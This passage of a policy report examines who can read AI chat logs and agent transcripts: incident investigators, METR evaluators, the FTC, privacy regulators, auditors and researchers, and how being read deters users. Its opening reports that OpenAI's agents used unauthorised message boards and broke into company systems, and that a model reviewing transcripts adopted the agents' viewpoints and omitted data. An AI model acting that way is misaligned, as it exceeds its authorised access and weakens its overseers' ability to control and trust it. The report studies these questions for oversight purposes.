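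The agreement also excluded some of the questions that matter most to the public, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and broke into more of the company's systems after July 13. The investigators had no mandate to examine either. In July METR had published a post on the access such inquiries might require. The Decoder's summary lists the models, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of training data. OpenAI provided the interviews and most of the transcripts.

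No team of people could have read all the transcripts in six days. If each ran to two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person working full time would need about 72 years to read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and it once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators didn't notice for some time. They concede that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Using another developer's downloadable model on OpenAI's computers would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, though that model might have read the transcripts less well.

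### What Anthropic removed from METR's next report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI usage. They would have learned almost nothing about the speed of research from conversations like Maria's.

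Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the August report, but readers could still compare these with the conclusions. Readers of the November report have to trust METR on some of the most important points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. That could work if a committee read it in private, since lawmakers could check the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's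 competitors.

Outside reviewers can use confidential evidence to correct a public claim. Anthropic showed METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

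Whether the public hears such a conclusion depends on the contract. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it didn't redact anything. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that, under the newer arrangement, six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and the company can't veto their findings. That access shouldn't extend to the business conversations Anthropic retains for its strongest models, since its own employees can't read those by default.

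### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can investigate a company without its invitation. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. The agency confirmed only that it was looking into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

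Curi's account of the documents doesn't mention users' chats. Transcripts of the companies' own agents would fit the request about security incidents, and the FTC could read them without learning anything about Maria. If the FTC did ask for users' chats, a provider could object that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for content, which a civil agency normally can't get. That objection might fail, since Judge Corley found in December that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. The FTC can avoid the problem by asking complainants to supply their own chats.

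The FTC can also order companies to provide information for a market study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power on chatbot makers in September 2025, though Claims Journal (2025) notes that such studies can take years. A study of how companies protect teenagers could start with the companies' internal test results and with conversations investigators have with the chatbots using fake teenage accounts. These would show what a chatbot can say to a fifteen-year-old, but not how often it does. To measure how often, the company could run software over a random sample of real conversations and report the counts. The FTC would then need to read only enough of them to check that the software had sorted them correctly.

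### Privacy regulators' powers

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has asked OpenAI for its records. The province's privacy law also lets the commissioner order an organisation to produce documents, including ones that contain personal information, and these can include conversation logs. The law probably applies to OpenAI even though the company is based outside the province, because the province's supreme court held in 2024 that it applied to Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company.

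To judge how OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, for example, the commissioner would need the flagged chats, the reviewers' notes and the messages in which managers decided not to call the police. Other users' chats would add little, unless the commissioner wanted to know whether OpenAI had treated similar cases differently.

Data protection authorities in the EU have a similar power under the GDPR, which entitles them to any personal data they need for their work. They can often investigate without seeing users' conversations. To check a provider's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days, for example, an authority could open 100 accounts, type a different nonsense phrase into each, delete the chats and have an engineer search the provider's storage for the phrases on day 31.

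### The auditors due by December 31

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording doesn't give auditors any particular right to read users' chats, so access will depend on each contract. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

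An auditor can check much of what matters to users without reading any chats. The access log shows who opened which chats, and the deletion test works as well for an auditor as for a regulator. But an auditor has to read some flagged chats to find out whether reviewers judge them fairly. With a random sample of 400 closed cases, the auditor could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. Reviewers would already have read the chats in those cases, so the audit wouldn't open any that were still private.

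Sampling is unlikely to find the dangerous chats that a provider's software missed. In the earlier example, the scanner and the second filter together missed about 60 dangerous chats in a billion, so an auditor would have to read nearly 17 million unflagged chats to expect to find one. The auditor could instead plant invented dangerous conversations and count how many the software flags. This would take far less work and wouldn't invade anyone's privacy, although invented threats may be easier to spot than real ones.

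### What the EU's AI Act makes companies log

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, to record events automatically. The records must help people spot risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, sets a different rule. National authorities can require a provider to hand over its logs, but must give reasons.

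None of these duties are in force yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both dates.

The Act specifies what the logs are for, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. If Maria applied for a job and software ranked her, the log could record the time, the software version, a reference number for her application, her score and whether a person overrode it. A regulator could use thousands of such entries to see that an update had lowered the scores of applicants with gaps in their employment, without reading what any of them wrote. The Act's most detailed list is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.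 Even there, the only inputs the log must contain are those that led to a match.

Some systems would probably need to keep the text of conversations. If a chatbot assessed emergency callers and failed to send an ambulance, investigators couldn't explain the mistake from only a time and a priority score. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so these duties don't require OpenAI to keep Maria's conversation about epilepsy. The duties are also compatible with zero data retention, because an employer that ranks applicants with Claude could keep the event log itself.

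### Researchers who study use or harm

Researchers have the weakest claim to chats, but arguably the widest range of reasons to want them. US law gives them no general right to a provider's logs. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies, describes how their rules can hinder even independent researchers who only want to test a model.

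A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots give people with epilepsy safe advice about night shifts can ask the chatbots, without reading logs. Someone studying what people use Claude for might need only summaries. Anthropic's Clio software groups conversations by topic and gives analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the text. But Anthropic still decides what to publish, and an outsider can't easily check whether the software has misread sarcasm or missed a small group of people in distress.

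Other questions, such as whether lonely people come to depend on a chatbot, require real conversations recorded over months. Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations. The WildChat project collected about a million ChatGPT conversations by offering people free access in return for consent. Donation avoids many privacy problems but can distort the results. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 47% of users had discussed their health with ChatGPT. If those users were half as likely as others to donate their chats, they would make up only 31% of donors.

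A random sample would avoid that bias, but the people in it wouldn't have agreed to take part. A provider could let researchers analyse de-identified chats on its own machines and take away only statistics. An ethics board should first ask whether test conversations or donated chats would answer the research question well enough.

### Independence and the cost of another reader

An outside reader is useful only if the company can't control what that reader finds. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close personal ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

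Wijk and colleagues' own account partly supports this. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has published findings that were awkward for both companies, so Gyges goes too far in denying that it is a meaningful check. But the objection about authority is sound. A law could give investigators access to a developer's agent logs after a serious incident, let them choose which transcripts to read, and stop the company from limiting their questions. Users would lose almost nothing, because those logs rarely contain their chats. The developer would risk exposing trade secrets, but the law could protect them with confidentiality rules.

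Users' chats are different, because an independent evaluator is still a stranger to the user. If an evaluator's laptop is stolen with Maria's diagnosis on it, the evaluator's freedom to publish doesn't help her. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and is talking to several other possible evaluators, so the number of outside organisations could grow quickly.

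Copying chats also creates a legal risk. Curi reports that the FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include evaluators, any chats they have copied could end up in a government file. A litigant could also try to subpoena the copies. An evaluator who needs users' chats should choose the sample but read it on the provider's machines, and keep only notes that don't identify anyone.

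## Estimating how far the prospect of being read deters users

A chilling effect is lawful use that people give up because somebody may be watching. For example, Maria might decide not to ask a chatbot about epilepsy and night shifts in case her employer finds out. Stopping a man from asking how to build a bomb is ordinary deterrence, which most people would welcome. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech* (2026) quotes a broader definition that covers anyone who holds back for self-protection, but people setting a policy on reading logs mainly need to know about the lawful questions it deters.

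EFF warns that people will stop asking sensitive questions if police can easily read them. This is plausible, but EFF gives no figures, and losing 1% of sensitive questions would matter much less than losing 30%.

### Four ways to measure it

An unasked question leaves no record, so researchers have to infer what is missing.

| Method | What researchers do | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Count sensitive questions before and after news of surveillance | Other events in the same weeks |
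| Notice experiment | Show users different notices at random and compare what they type | Users may ignore the notice, or behave differently in a study |
| Survey | Ask many people whether they have held back | Poor memory, and answers that people think sound sensible |
| Interviews | Ask a few people what they withheld and why | Small samples, usually of people who still use the product |

Survey answers can be hard to interpret. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25% of US adults who had heard of the government's surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 17% had changed how they used search engines. These changes are self-reported and might be anything from setting a new password to avoiding a subject altogether.

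### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how the agency collected people's internet data. Few people had expected this, so researchers could treat the disclosure as a natural experiment.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security looks for on social media. The analysis fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

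views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since June 2013

"After" is 0 before the leaks and 1 from then on, so *c* measures the sudden drop and *d* the change in the trend. Views dropped immediately by about a third. But the article on Hamas distorted the totals, because its readership soared during two conflicts in Gaza. Excluding that article, the drop was 24%, and the trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month before the leaks to a loss of about 26,000 a month after them.

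Traffic to Wikipedia as a whole fell that month too, so the result depends heavily on the comparison group.

| Articles | Immediate drop in views |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, without Hamas | 24% |
| The 30 terrorism articles of most concern for privacy | 26%, or 25% after a correction for months that resemble their neighbours |
| US security agencies and related subjects | 19%, or 7% after the same correction |
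| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Views of the 30 terrorism articles fell by 7 percentage points more than views of the security articles before the correction, and by 18 points more after it. The gap with the infrastructure articles is 24 points. Penney stresses that the falls in the two comparison groups were not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that views of the terrorism articles fell by significantly more.

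The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the study counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to their phones. That gradual shift could explain part of the downward trend, but it is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in one month.

Penney also had 415 people rate how likely they were to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint of 3, so on average people leaned towards not avoiding the subjects, though Penney takes the result as a sign of a possible chilling effect.

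The effect on searches was smaller. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity, across eleven countries. US searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the government fell by about 5%. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive terms such as "gender reassignment", although people in other countries did. Google Trends gives only a term's relative popularity, so the 5% does not show how many searches were lost. Penney borrowed the keyword list from this research, and both studies rely on the same event, so they support each other less than two independent tests would.

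Other data from those months suggest that the public soon lost interest. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked US searches on Bing, visits to pages about privacy and the use of Tor, a system that hides what people browse. Searches and page visits rose briefly and fell back, and Tor gained at most about 15,000 users. These figures would miss people who stopped reading about a subject such as dirty bombs instead of looking for ways to protect their privacy.

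People therefore probably read about terrorism and searched for it somewhat less after the leaks. It is unclear how long this lasted, because the Wikipedia data end 14 months after the leaks.

None of this evidence is about chatbots. Maria probably fears her manager more than the NSA, and epilepsy is closer to the personal subjects that Americans went on searching for. But a chat reveals much more than a search term, and recent news about chatbots has included the arrest of an individual user. Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, notes that a driver who panics on seeing a police car might not care about mass surveillance, because the police car suggests interest in that driver in particular. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, also found evidence that people hold back when someone in their social network receives a legal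 demand. The effect on chatbot use could be well below 5% or well above it.

### What chatbot users say they hold back

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Ten took steps to protect their privacy, mostly by leaving out names and dates or disguising the story. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old character in a book. These ten said the precautions made them far more comfortable sharing their feelings.

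They had disguised their questions instead of dropping them, which a Wikipedia reader can't do. But disguising a question can make the answer less useful, since a chatbot that doesn't know Maria works nights can't warn her about losing sleep.

The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, and five thought resistance was pointless. Seven of the 21 wrongly believed health-privacy laws such as HIPAA covered their chats. People like them might become more careful if they learned the truth, so their present behaviour may understate the effect of a clear notice.

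A friendly chatbot encourages users to share more. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 US users, almost all of whom said they shared more when the chatbot seemed to understand them. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. But one participant was less willing to tell ChatGPT deeply personal details because the chats "might get read", and expected to tell more to a chatbot designed for empathy because they assumed its makers would take security more seriously. If a provider made its chatbot warmer in the same month that it announced human review, the two changes could cancel out and hide the deterrent effect of review.

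Tran and colleagues' survey tested attitudes to sharing under different conditions, but respondents were rating imaginary scenarios, not deciding what to type. Neither the survey nor the interviews varied a notice while people were chatting, or compared their questions before and after a news story.

OpenAI could make the before-and-after comparison from its own records. Two obvious dates are May 2025, when a court ordered it to stop deleting chats, and February 2026, when coverage of the Tumbler Ridge shooting began. It should follow the same accounts throughout, so that activity from new users doesn't hide a decline among existing ones. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) did this with 9,818 Twitter accounts in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* and found evidence that people posted less after automated copyright threats. For Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI would do better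 to count health questions than questions about violence, because the news probably prompted many people to ask about shootings, much as the Gaza conflicts sent readers to the Hamas article.

### Why heavy use proves little

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) concludes that continued use of chatbots is not evidence of trust or acceptance. This counters the argument that users aren't deterred because they know companies store their chats and confide anyway. The study covered 18 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Many saw the risks but carried on because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because they thought it protected their data better, and others used temporary chats. Neither choice would show up in an industry-wide count of conversations.

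Total use can also rise while users ask fewer sensitive questions. Suppose users ask a chatbot 100 million questions a week, of which 4 million are sensitive, and fear of being read removes a quarter of the sensitive ones. The total falls by only 1%. If the service grows by 3% over the same period, its owner will see use rise by about 2% and may conclude that users don't mind being read.

The interview studies have a related limitation because they recruited people who already used chatbots. Kwesi and colleagues required at least monthly use for mental health, and Vecchione and colleagues required weekly use, so anyone who had given up such conversations out of fear couldn't take part.

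The prospect of being read probably doesn't deter some users. Seven of the people who took no precautions in Kwesi and colleagues' study acknowledged possible harm but cared more about immediate relief. A notice might not change what they type. Reading their chats could still harm them, since people with nowhere else to go would then be the most exposed.

### Lost help and displaced work

How much harm a chilling effect does depends on what people do instead of using the chatbot. One participant told Vecchione and colleagues that a chatbot's constant questions had made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist resolved the problem. If someone like her sees a therapist sooner because of a notice that chats may be read, she may be better off, but someone who can't pay for a therapist may tell nobody.

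The size of the deterrent effect matters most for safety measures meant to help people in crisis. Suppose a chatbot persuades 5% of the suicidal users who confide in it to call a helpline, and human review gets help to another 0.5%. If the prospect of review stopped more than about 9% of these users from confiding, and they found no help elsewhere, fewer people would get help than without review. These figures are invented, but they show how a small deterrent effect could outweigh the benefit of review.

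When employees ask fewer sensitive questions on their work accounts, they may have stopped asking or may only have moved to personal accounts. The firm's logs would look the same in either case.

If the prospect of being read deters users, the logs would also mislead people who read them for good reasons. Suppose many people with epilepsy stop mentioning it to a chatbot, and a regulator then samples chats to learn how the chatbot responds to them. The sample would contain too few chats that mention epilepsy, and those might come from unusually trusting or desperate users.

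### A study that would measure the effect

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of expecting to be read from the effects of other news. Researchers would give 7,000 adults free use of a chatbot for eight weeks. They would advertise a study of how people use AI, without mentioning privacy, to avoid attracting volunteers unusually worried about it. Kwesi et al. and Cao et al. recruited in much the same way. In the consent form, the researchers would truthfully tell everyone that software scans the chats and that staff may read any it flags.

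For the first four weeks, nobody would see a reminder. Half the participants, chosen at random, would then see a line above the typing box saying that staff may read flagged chats and report serious threats to the police. The comparison group would see a line of the same length saying that the chatbot can make mistakes.

The main outcome would be the number of lawful, sensitive questions each person asked in the second four weeks, covering subjects such as health, debt, legal trouble and abuse. Software would count these inside sealed hardware and give the researchers only totals, because otherwise the study would add yet another reader. The researchers would need three further measures to interpret the result:

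- Ordinary questions, such as requests for recipes. If these fell equally, the reminder might simply be annoying people.
- Names, dates and places in the sensitive questions. A fall here would suggest that people were disguising their stories.
- A final survey asking where people took the questions they withheld, whether to a doctor, a friend, another chatbot or nobody.

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose people ask an average of four sensitive questions in four weeks, with a standard deviation of eight because a few people ask many. Suppose adjusting for each person's first four weeks halves the variance, from 64 to 32. Each group then needs about 15.7 × 32 ÷ d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d questions per person at the 5% significance level.

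| Fall in sensitive questions | Difference per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 question | About 500 |
| 10% | 0.4 | About 3,100 |
| 5% | 0.2 | About 12,500 |

With 3,500 people in each group, the study could still detect a 10% fall if a tenth of the participants dropped out. Detecting an effect as small as the one on Google searches would require drawing participants from a provider's own user base.

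The experiment would probably underestimate the full effect, because the comparison group would also have read the consent form. Researchers could add a third group whose chats no person could open, and tell them so in a line above the typing box. An outside auditor should confirm that promise, since one participant in Cao and colleagues' study said that independent proof of deletion would give him much more confidence.

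The researchers would also have to screen out people in acute distress, as Vecchione and colleagues did, so they would learn nothing about the users for whom silence could be most dangerous. They could interview people who had recently contacted a crisis service and ask whether they had avoided telling a chatbot about their distress, and why, though these interviews would miss anyone who never asked for help.
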